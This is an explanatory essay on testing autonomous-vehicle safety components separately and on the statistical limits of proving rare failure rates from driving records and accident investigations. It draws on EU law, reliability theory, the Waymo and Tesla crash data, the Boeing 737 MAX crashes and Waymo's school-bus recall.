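# Testing the safety components of autonomous systems separately, and the limits of learning from rare accidents

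## What is a safety component, and what does it mean to test one independently?

A safety component is a part of a machine whose function is to prevent harm, or whose failure can cause it. Examples include the guard on a circular saw and the software that detects pedestrians in a driverless car's camera images. Engineers commonly test such parts on their own before fitting them to the machine. This matters more for autonomous systems, which sense and act on their surroundings without a human operator, because good ones seldom hurt anyone. Their makers therefore have few accidents or failures to study, and makers of driverless cars would have to drive enormous distances to collect more.

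Tests of individual parts are another source of evidence. A laboratory can run a pedestrian detector on thousands of images of dark crossings in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk. How far the results apply to the whole car depends on how the parts work together and on what "independently" means, a word that engineers and lawmakers use in several senses.

### A car that must brake

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a crossing at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Six parts are involved in stopping the car, and enough of them have to work for it to stop in time.

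| Part | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Images, several per second | A box around each pedestrian it finds, with a confidence score |
| Radar detector | Radio echoes | The distance and closing speed of each object |
| Tracker | The output of both detectors over time | A running estimate of where the pedestrian is and is heading |
| Planner | The track, the road layout, the car's own speed | A command to steer, hold speed or brake |
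| Monitor | The planner's command and the track | The same command, or an emergency stop if the command is unsafe |
| Brakes | The command | Friction at the wheels |

The two detectors are channels, meaning parts that do the same job in parallel. Real designs differ in the details. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator and has a radar tracker and a camera-based pedestrian recogniser.

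*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) describes a simplified version of the scene. A car drives at a constant speed *v* along a straight, single-lane road on which stationary obstacles appear. Its perception system estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle *f* times a second, and the car brakes as hard as the road surface allows once an estimate falls below a threshold *c*. The car needs a distance *b* to stop, which leaves a buffer of *c* − *b*. It travels *v*/*f* between estimates, so the system makes roughly (*c* − *b*)*f*/*v* estimates while the car crosses the buffer. If none of them is below *c*, the car hits the obstacle.

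Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and can decelerate at 7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is about 14 metres. A threshold of 25 metres then leaves a buffer of 11 metres, and at ten estimates a second the perception system has eight chances to trigger the brakes. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 24 metres and the buffer shrinks to less than the car covers between two estimates, even though the detectors are just as good as before.

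The buffer is an example of a margin, the distance between the conditions a part meets and the conditions at which it would fail its task. Whether wet roads count depends on the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate. A 25-metre threshold may be adequate for a domain of dry streets but inadequate for one that includes rain.

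An accident is an event that causes harm, such as the car striking the pedestrian. An incident is any reportable unsafe event, harmful or not. A near miss is an incident that almost caused harm, such as the car stopping half a metre from the pedestrian. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already requires the European Commission to consider serious "close calls" as well as accidents when it decides which kinds of machinery need stricter assessment.

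### Safety components in European law

All six parts of the car are safety components by function. The monitor exists only to prevent harm. The planner's purpose is to get the passengers somewhere, but it also counts because a bad plan can kill people. The software that picks the music falls outside the definition because it neither prevents harm nor can cause it.

The EU's AI Act defines a safety component in much the same way. Under Article 3(14), it is a component that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or their property. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept both criteria but specified that a component has a safety function if its provider means it to prevent or lessen dangers to people or property. Lawmakers said they made the change because the old wording left providers unsure and risked classifying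 too many systems as high-risk. A new paragraph therefore excludes AI systems that serve solely for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes, but the next paragraph readmits any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. These changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The second half of that definition matters a lot for cars. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a guidance page that quotes the older wording, gives the example of lane assistance, which is a safety component because it could steer the car into a collision, even though the provider may intend it only to make driving more pleasant.

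The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower because a safety component must meet all four of its conditions. The component must be designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, its failure must endanger people, its supplier must place it on the market independently, and the machine must be able to function without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The regulation excludes motor vehicles, so a driverless warehouse truck built from the same six parts is a fairer comparison. A monitor sold separately would qualify as a safety component, but the planner would not, because the truck cannot drive itself without one.

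The Machinery Regulation's list of higher-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The next entry covers machinery with such systems built in, so it includes systems that are not sold separately. Both must be assessed by a third party, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. However, the regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A pedestrian detector learns from data, but its makers may freeze it before they sell it, and it is not obvious that a frozen network counts as self-evolving.

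The *EU AI Act* applies to cars indirectly. Article 109 requires lawmakers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write detailed rules for AI safety components under the EU's vehicle safety regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to a similar arrangement and requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Three meanings of "independent"

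When an engineer says that a detector has passed independent tests, she may mean that the detector ran alone, on inputs she chose, against a pass criterion of its own. That property of a part is independent testability. She may instead mean that somebody other than the manufacturer did the testing, which is what the third-party rule for machinery demands. An outside body can test a whole car, and a manufacturer can test a single part in its own laboratory, so neither property brings the other with it. (The phrase "independently placed on the market" uses the word in a purely commercial sense.)

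Two parts fail independently if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. This is different from testing a part independently.

The two detectors can be tested separately and still fail together. An engineer can score the camera detector on stored images without the radar, and the radar detector on recorded echoes without the camera. But a parked van can hide a child from both sensors, and if both detectors learned from the same test drives, those drives may not have included a person in a wheelchair. Engineers call a circumstance that makes several parts fail together a common cause. If every miss has a common cause, the pair misses as often as either detector does by itself. An engineer cannot learn this from the two separate scores, because neither test records what the other detector did in the same scene.

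Practitioners do rely on components failing independently. In the interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one engineer described running several detection algorithms in parallel because "it's very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". The engineer explained that this was a way to arrive at reasonable requirements for each component. The reasoning is sound only if the algorithms' misses are close to independent, and the quoted remarks include no measurement of that.

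ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics, lets designers split one demanding safety requirement into redundant ones, each with a lower integrity rating and so a lighter burden of proof. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) explains that the lower ratings apply only if the redundant requirements are assigned to "sufficiently independent" elements. Otherwise each requirement keeps the original rating. Sari and Reuss apply this rule to chains of camera, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder). They also propose extending the analysis of shared failures to the technological shortcomings of the sensors and algorithms, since a detector can miss a pedestrian even when all its circuits work.

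Even a single detector that looks twice does not get two independent chances. The perception system that Vaicenavicius and colleagues analyse processes each frame of sensor data separately, but they point out that the frames are "certainly not independent". For example, a pedestrian who is hard to detect because of a dark coat will still be wearing it a tenth of a second later. The researchers therefore assume the worst case in their safety calculation, in which all the misses occur together.

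### What a part needs before anyone can test it alone

Testing a part independently requires five things, and if even one is missing, the result may mean little. The part needs a defined interface, so that everyone agrees what goes in and what comes out. It needs its own specification, because a tester cannot work out from "the car shall not hit pedestrians" what a tracker should output. The tester must be able to control the inputs and must have some way to judge whether an output is right. The test inputs must also resemble those the part will receive in use.

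Machinery law already includes a modest version of this idea. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be designed so that users can test the safety functions, where applicable, and suppliers must provide any special equipment needed for the tests. Manufacturers must also assess how components interact, because the safety of the whole machine depends on those interactions too.

A brake actuator meets the demands easily. It takes a command and produces a force. An engineer can specify how much force, within how many milliseconds, and over what range of temperature and wear. A test rig supplies the commands, and gauge readings show whether the actuator passed. Someone still has to choose sensible temperatures, but only a few quantities matter, and the tester can measure them all.

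The interface and inputs of a pedestrian detector are easy to handle in a test, because the tester can replay any images. It is also possible, up to a point, to write a requirement for the detector alone. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions. Borg and colleagues require their recogniser to identify pedestrians once the radar tracker estimates the time to collision at under four seconds, so the camera's task depends on the output of another part.

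The difficulty is defining "pedestrian", which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) treats as an "unspecifiable concept". One can try to define a pedestrian in formal logic as a thing with legs, a torso, arms and a head, but then one has to define a leg, and a leg in a long coat is no easier to define in pixels than a person is. In practice, developers use training examples instead of a definition. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an "implicit specification" of what the detector should find, and says that nobody knows how to state that specification rigorously.

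*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that the specification for a pedestrian detector list the features that affect detection within the operational design domain, such as pose, clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. The specification would then set a detection range, with limits on timing and uncertainty, for each driving situation. Testers can use the list to decide which images to collect, but they can't tell from it whether it is complete, so a pass shows only that the detector did well on the kinds of pedestrians somebody thought to include. What a pass shows also depends on whether the test images were kept out of training, as AMLAS requires, and on where they came from. Borg and colleagues generated their images in a simulator and found that this particularly limited the value of the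 images with no pedestrian in them.

The planner is harder still to test, because its actions change its later inputs. Suppose engineers feed it a recording in which a human driver braked 30 metres from the crossing, and the planner calls for the brakes at 40 metres. The recording doesn't change in response, so the next input shows a car that has not slowed down. A test that replays recorded inputs is called an open-loop test. It can show that the planner and the driver disagreed, but not whether the planner's car would have stopped or whether the pedestrian would have walked on after seeing it slow.

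A closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it meets next, can answer those questions. It requires a test track or a simulator, and a simulator also needs a model of how pedestrians behave. The simulated result then depends on both the planner and the pedestrian model, so the test no longer fully isolates the planner. Judging the planner is also awkward because braking at 40 metres and braking at 35 may both be right, and the tester has to score a whole sequence of commands by its outcome.

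Closed-loop tests also matter for detectors, even though detectors do not steer. Borg and colleagues put their recogniser into a simulated car that brakes, partly because earlier work had found that many safety violations do not show up when the model is tested alone. In the example of the car with eight chances to see each pedestrian, a detector that misses eight different pedestrians once each does no harm, while one that misses the same pedestrian eight times in a row never detects that person at all. A score that counts misses per image rates the two detectors the same.

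## How much driving would show that a rare failure is rare?

Tests of a single part don't show how the whole car will behave, so an obvious check is to put the car on the road and count its failures. This works well if failures are common, but if the car almost never fails, the tester has to infer a failure rate from a record with no failures.

If a car fails at an unknown but constant rate of λ failures per mile, the probability that it drives *N* miles without failing is e^(−λ*N*), which shrinks as λ grows. Setting this probability to a small value α gives λ = −ln(α)/*N*, the failure rate at which a clean record would occur with probability only α. After *N* clean miles, we can claim with confidence 1 − α that the true rate is below that value. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3, so the bound is about 3/*N*. A million clean miles therefore support a claim of fewer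 than three failures per million miles, but not fewer than one, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of a clean first million.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, applied this bound to road deaths. It used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death.

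Even then, the makers would have shown only that their car is no deadlier than human drivers, and a better car could easily fail the test. A car that kills 20% fewer people than human drivers do has only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one that kills 80% fewer has a 55% chance. After one death, the makers could still make their case, but they would need about 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

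Proving a modest improvement takes far longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a car that is 20% safer would need about 11 billion miles of testing, which would take the same hundred cars 500 years. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the safer car about 96. Chance alone moves a count of 96 up or down by about 10, so a gap of 24 is just wide enough to be convincing. A large improvement takes much less driving to prove. If a car caused 80% fewer deaths, 580 million miles of testing would have about seven chances in eight of showing that it was safer than human drivers.

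### Software that should almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars existed. Their usual target for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is less than one per billion flight hours. By the 3/*N* rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to show that software meets this target. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

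In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded from this kind of arithmetic that testing cannot establish such rates in any practical amount of time. They also argued that using several separately written versions of a program would not solve the problem, because nobody could demonstrate that the versions fail independently.

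Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose she begins with no preference among the rates and then watches the software run for *T* hours without failing. The probability that it survives another *t* hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting a second year, and she would have to watch it run without failing for nineteen years to be 95% sure of the next one. A few thousand hours of testing can convince her that the failure rate is one per billion hours only if she more or less believed it at the start.

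A prior can be useful if evidence supports it. Suppose an assessor thinks a new car is equally likely to be ten times safer than human drivers or twice as deadly. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that the car is the deadly kind falls from 50% to 11%. If design reviews and tests of the parts had lowered that probability to 5% before the driving began, the same miles would bring it below 1%. The hard part is defending the 5%, because the road miles can't be used as evidence for it.

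Software updates make this evidence less useful, because the car drove its clean miles with the old software. Suppose the assessor has lowered her probability that the car is deadly to 0.7%, and the makers then release an update that she thinks has a 5% chance of turning a safe car into a deadly one. Her probability rises to nearly 6%, slightly higher than before the car drove its 100 million miles. She could worry less about an update that only redraws a map than about one that replaces the planner. But she has to estimate an update's risk from what changed, which she can't learn from more evidence about the old version.

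### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has by far the longest American record of driving with nobody at the wheel. In June, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million such miles to the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than its human benchmark. Its safety page, since updated to the end of June 2026, gives 271.3 million miles and 95% fewer of these crashes, a reduction of 55. Those figures imply that Waymo had three such crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Luck may have kept the count as low as three, but the long-run average over that distance is unlikely to exceed about nine, which is still far below 58.

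Waymo calculates these figures itself, using a method its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from reports the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes the data so others can check the calculations. Its human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault, and Waymo classifies each one by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside its car.

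People often don't report minor crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark for crashes with any injury, using a federal estimate that 32% of them go unreported. The corrected benchmark is 3.77 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction.

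It is harder to say whether the benchmark uses the right human drivers. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026) when Waymo's record stood at 127 million miles, argued that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and it does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are now, and that nobody has good figures for the miles sober drivers cover. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. So newer cars explain little of the gap, but the study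 does not show how much of it is due to drunk driving or time of day.

Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in Waymo's June announcement that the consistency across cities helped support the conclusions. But some cities still have very little data. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but over the same 8.6 million miles human drivers would have had only about two such crashes on average, and about 15% of the time they would have had none.

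The overall result has also held up as the fleet has grown. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the company's first 7.1 million miles, against a human rate of 2.80. Waymo's rate is higher today, but the early figure was based on only about three crashes and the new one on about 180. The benchmark has risen too, partly because Waymo changed how it accounts for location. The reductions are similar, 85% then and 82% now.

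### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had caused no deaths, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one.

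Waymo's record includes at least two deaths if every fatal crash involving its cars counts. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck him. If these are the only two, the fleet's long-run death rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than a tenth of the national rate to more than twice it.

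If we left out both crashes because other drivers ran into the Waymo, we would also have to leave drivers who were hit through no fault of their own out of the human benchmark, and police mileage data do not sort drivers that way. The national rate is also only a rough guide, because it includes freeways and counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts the vehicles involved in each crash. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles, so mixing the two measures would make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

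A 95% fall in crashes causing "serious injury or worse" also does not show that deaths have fallen by 95%. The category combines serious injuries and deaths, and three crashes are too few to show whether deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries.

### How long a new release takes to earn its own record

The 271 million miles also come from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo pools them because splitting the data would make the results less certain, and notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking have long pooled systems from several manufacturers. Recent miles make up a large share of the total, with roughly 50 million driven between April and June. But the pooled average still describes the technology over its history rather than the current release alone.

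Waymo's fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week. The table shows how long a new release would have to drive without a crash of the given kind before its own miles alone were enough to conclude that it is no worse than the human benchmark. The first three rates are Waymo's benchmarks, and the last is the national death rate.

| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
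|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | About a day and a half |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million | About three days |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million | Three and a half weeks |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | Sixteen months |

Waymo's cars do have crashes with minor injuries, so in practice the first two rows would take somewhat longer. Still, within days the company could detect a release that injures people as often as human drivers do. To do the same for deaths, it would have to leave its software unchanged for well over a year. Waymo assesses each new version against a set of acceptance criteria before deployment, rather than relying on road mileage to approve it. This assessment is part of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

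### Tesla's three million miles

Tesla's record is much shorter. In July 2026, its head of AI claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 miles without supervision (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The website Live in the Future (2026) applied the 3/*N* rule to this claim. To show a rate below the human rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla would have needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash, nearly three times what it had.

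Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises Tesla's safety report, which covers 3.1 million miles driven with no safety employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Tesla reports that its robotaxis injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

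The value of each zero depends on how many events one should have expected. By the 3/*N* rule, the injury rate is below about one per million miles, roughly a third of Tesla's estimate for human drivers. Human drivers would almost never drive 3.1 million miles without an injury crash, and would avoid an airbag deployment less than 2% of the time. But they would avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist about 59% of the time, so one would expect zero such collisions from ordinary drivers. One would also expect zero serious injuries, because at Waymo's benchmark for Austin, where Tesla drove two-thirds of its miles, human drivers would average about half a serious crash over that distance.

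Tesla's injury figure also counts only injuries from collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Its report describes one excluded crash, in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. Waymo's rules would include that crash. Counting it would give one injury crash instead of none and raise the upper limit from about one per million miles to about 1.5. That is still below the human estimate, but the comparison is fair only if the 9.1 human crashes exclude the same kinds of collision.

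Driving conditions differ as well. Tesla's robotaxis run mainly at low speeds in limited areas and stay off highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), which relays reporting by Electrek. In 43 robotaxi crash reports to NHTSA, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. These speeds cover only crashes, some of which happened while the robotaxi was standing still, so they don't show how fast the fleet normally drives. Some of the 43 crashes happened with a safety monitor on board, but Tesla's total of 3.1 million miles excludes such trips, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The total also excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law still requires a safety driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

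On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether this included supervised driving. If it did, the figure cannot simply replace the 3.1 million in these calculations, because a person on board may have prevented some crashes that would otherwise have been counted.

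### Rare faults inside a good average

Dividing a driving record by circumstance quickly leaves too little data for a precise estimate. Tesla's robotaxis drove 113,000 of their 3.1 million miles in the rain. With no injuries in those 113,000 miles, the upper limit on the injury rate is about 27 per million miles, nine times the human rate that Tesla estimates for all conditions. Tesla's cars could be far more dangerous than human drivers in the rain and would probably still have caused no injuries over that distance.

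Waymo has enough data to compare its cars with the benchmark by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Engineers can measure the reduction in rear-end crashes because these crashes are common. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused injuries.

A rarer fault may not appear in the crash data. Suppose some unusual combination of circumstances makes a Waymo car kill someone once every 300 million miles. There is a 40% chance that this has not happened in the 271 million miles driven so far, and even if it has, it would have added about one crash to a total that should have reached 58. A fleet ten times the size would kill someone in this way about every seven or eight weeks.

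A fault can also be fairly frequent without affecting the averages, as long as nobody gets hurt. Waymo's cars in Austin illegally passed stopped school buses, yet the company reports no serious-injury crashes there.

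## How much can be learned from rare accidents?

Besides counting accidents, engineers can investigate each one and repair whatever caused it. If they did this perfectly every time, the system would get safer with each accident. How quickly it improved would depend on whether a few common faults or many rare ones caused the harm.

### Repairing one fault at a time

Suppose a fleet's software contains 1,000 faults, and each causes, on average, one accident per 10 million hours of driving. Together they cause one accident every 10,000 hours. Suppose also that investigators always identify each fault after its first accident, and engineers always remove it without breaking anything else.

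Each fault has about a 90% chance of causing no accident in the fleet's first million hours. In that time, about 95 of the 1,000 faults cause an accident, and engineers remove those faults. Even though investigators correctly identify the cause of every accident, about 905 faults remain and the accident rate falls by less than 10%. Halving the rate would take about 7 million hours and 500 accidents, and cutting it by 90% would take 23 million hours and 900 accidents.

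Now suppose that a single fault causes all the accidents, at the same total rate of one every 10,000 hours. Engineers remove the fault after the first accident, so there is less than a 1% chance that it is still there after 50,000 hours.

As with clean miles, the chance that a fault with an accident rate of λ per hour causes no accident in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). The expected accident rate after *t* hours is therefore the sum of λ·e^(−λ*t*) over all the faults. The term for a single fault is largest when λ equals 1/*t*. After a million hours, faults that cause accidents far more often than once in a million hours are almost certainly gone. Faults that cause accidents far less often each add little to the total, but there may be a great many of them.

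Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) worked out a worst case in *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction*. If a program starts with *N* faults of unknown rates and engineers remove each one perfectly when it first appears, the expected failure rate after *t* hours is at most *N*/(2.718*t*). With 1,000 faults, this bound guarantees an expected rate below one accident per million hours only after about 370 million hours.

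When a system has both common and rare faults, extrapolating from early improvement can greatly overstate later progress. Suppose one common fault causes half of the accidents, and 500 rare faults, each causing an accident on average once in 10 million hours, cause the other half. The first 100,000 hours almost certainly expose the common fault, and fixing it halves the accident rate. Fixing the faults exposed in the next 900,000 hours reduces the remaining rate by only about 9%.

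Real programs probably have faults that cause failures at many rates. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that each fault's failure rate is a fixed fraction of the previous fault's, so a few faults have high rates and many have low ones. If that is right, the formula above implies that the total failure rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. Each tenfold improvement then takes ten times as much use as the last. The model also allows an infinite number of faults, because a repair can introduce new ones.

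The best-known data on how often individual software faults cause problems come from *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Adams, 1984), which estimated these rates from service records for IBM's large software products. About a third of the faults would each affect a customer running the software on one machine only once in about 5,000 years. About 2% would each affect such a customer at least once every five years, and these caused a large share of the problems customers had.

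IBM could find the rare faults only because so many customers ran the same code. If 10,000 machines run a program, a fault that appears once in 5,000 machine-years turns up about twice a year. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing the few frequent faults that customers found early. After a product had been in use for a long time, a typical user was better off leaving most newly found faults alone until they caused trouble, partly because the repair might introduce a new fault. That advice is reasonable for software whose failures only waste time, but harder to accept when the first failure may kill someone.

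### Why investigators may repair the wrong thing

The calculation so far assumes that one accident is enough to identify its cause. Suppose instead that investigators find three equally plausible causes for a crash, and engineers repair one. The chance that this removes the fault is one in three. If the fault causes a crash once in 10 million hours, the fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a similar crash before the engineers could be 95% confident from the road record that the repair had worked. They could repair all three suspected causes, but at least two of the repairs would be unnecessary, and each of those might introduce a new fault.

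*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations try to get around this shortage of cases. They examine a single event in detail, collect many people's interpretations of it, and imagine how it might have turned out differently. March, Sproull and Tamuz warn that an organisation can arrive at a stable, widely shared account of an event that does not help it predict or control what happens next. For example, an airline and its regulator may both accept the explanation in an accident report but still have no second crash to test it against.

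Knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgement of what came before. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people descriptions of historical events and asked how likely various endings had been. Those who had been told that a particular ending occurred rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know. An investigator who knows that a car hit a pedestrian after its detector flickered may see the flicker as an obvious warning. To find out whether it was, she would have to know how often detectors flicker when nothing goes wrong.

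Amalberti (2001) argues in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* that these difficulties get worse as a system gets safer. He focuses mainly on systems such as commercial aviation, which have less than about one disaster per million events. In a less safe system, an accident often follows from a serious breakdown or error that engineers can eliminate. In a very safe one, he says, accidents tend to come from combinations of ordinary events, none of which would be dangerous by itself, so reports of individual errors and breakdowns become less useful for predicting the next disaster.

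Amalberti also thinks that the usual response to an accident, adding a rule or a technical protection, eventually stops working. The exact combination of events was unlikely to happen again anyway, and the additions accumulate until the system is harder to operate and understand. This argument rests largely on experience, and it does not show that every repair after an accident in a very safe system is useless. If a rare accident exposes a simple defect in a part that every vehicle shares, fixing the part may prevent many more accidents.

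### The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had such a defect. On 29 October 2018, seventeen months after the model entered service, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The plane had a new automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor gave false readings. The pilots repeatedly pulled the nose back up, but MCAS kept pushing it down.

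Investigators recovered the flight data recorder within days, so the main facts were available early. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in an emergency directive that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements, and told crews to follow an existing procedure for switching off the motor that moves the tail. The directive did not mention MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual. Boeing began working on a software fix, and airlines kept flying the plane.

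In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet that would grow to around 4,800 planes (US House transportation committee, final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly if the sensor failed. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and they switched the motor back on.

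The FAA's estimate implied only about a 1% chance of a second crash so soon. If each of the 4,800 planes flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per 10,000 plane-years. Airlines had an average of about 300 of the planes between the two crashes, for a total of about 110 plane-years. Bad luck could explain the second crash, but it is much more likely that the estimate was too low because real crews coped far less well than the FAA had assumed.

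Boeing had made a similar assumption before the plane carried passengers. American accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that caused the movement in both crashes. The pilots in the simulator therefore did not face the confusing alarms that the failure also triggered. After the first crash, engineers identified the faulty input and the function that acted on it, but they did not correct the assumption about pilots that made it seem safe to keep flying.

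### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Waymo had much better conditions for learning when its robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses. The failures were frequent and hurt nobody, and cameras on the buses recorded many of them. Waymo also owned all the cars, so it could send the same fix to the whole fleet.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no one in the driver's seat stopped correctly for a school bus in Atlanta, but then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side while students were getting off. The regulator NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA thought similar incidents had very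 likely happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo gave its own explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed in December. Its software already had a feature to stop the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released a version that used a different method to predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and made the car drive on to clear the road. Waymo said that the feature caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed.

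The first event that Waymo traced to this fault also took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and found the cause. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It began installing the fix on 5 November and finished on all affected cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

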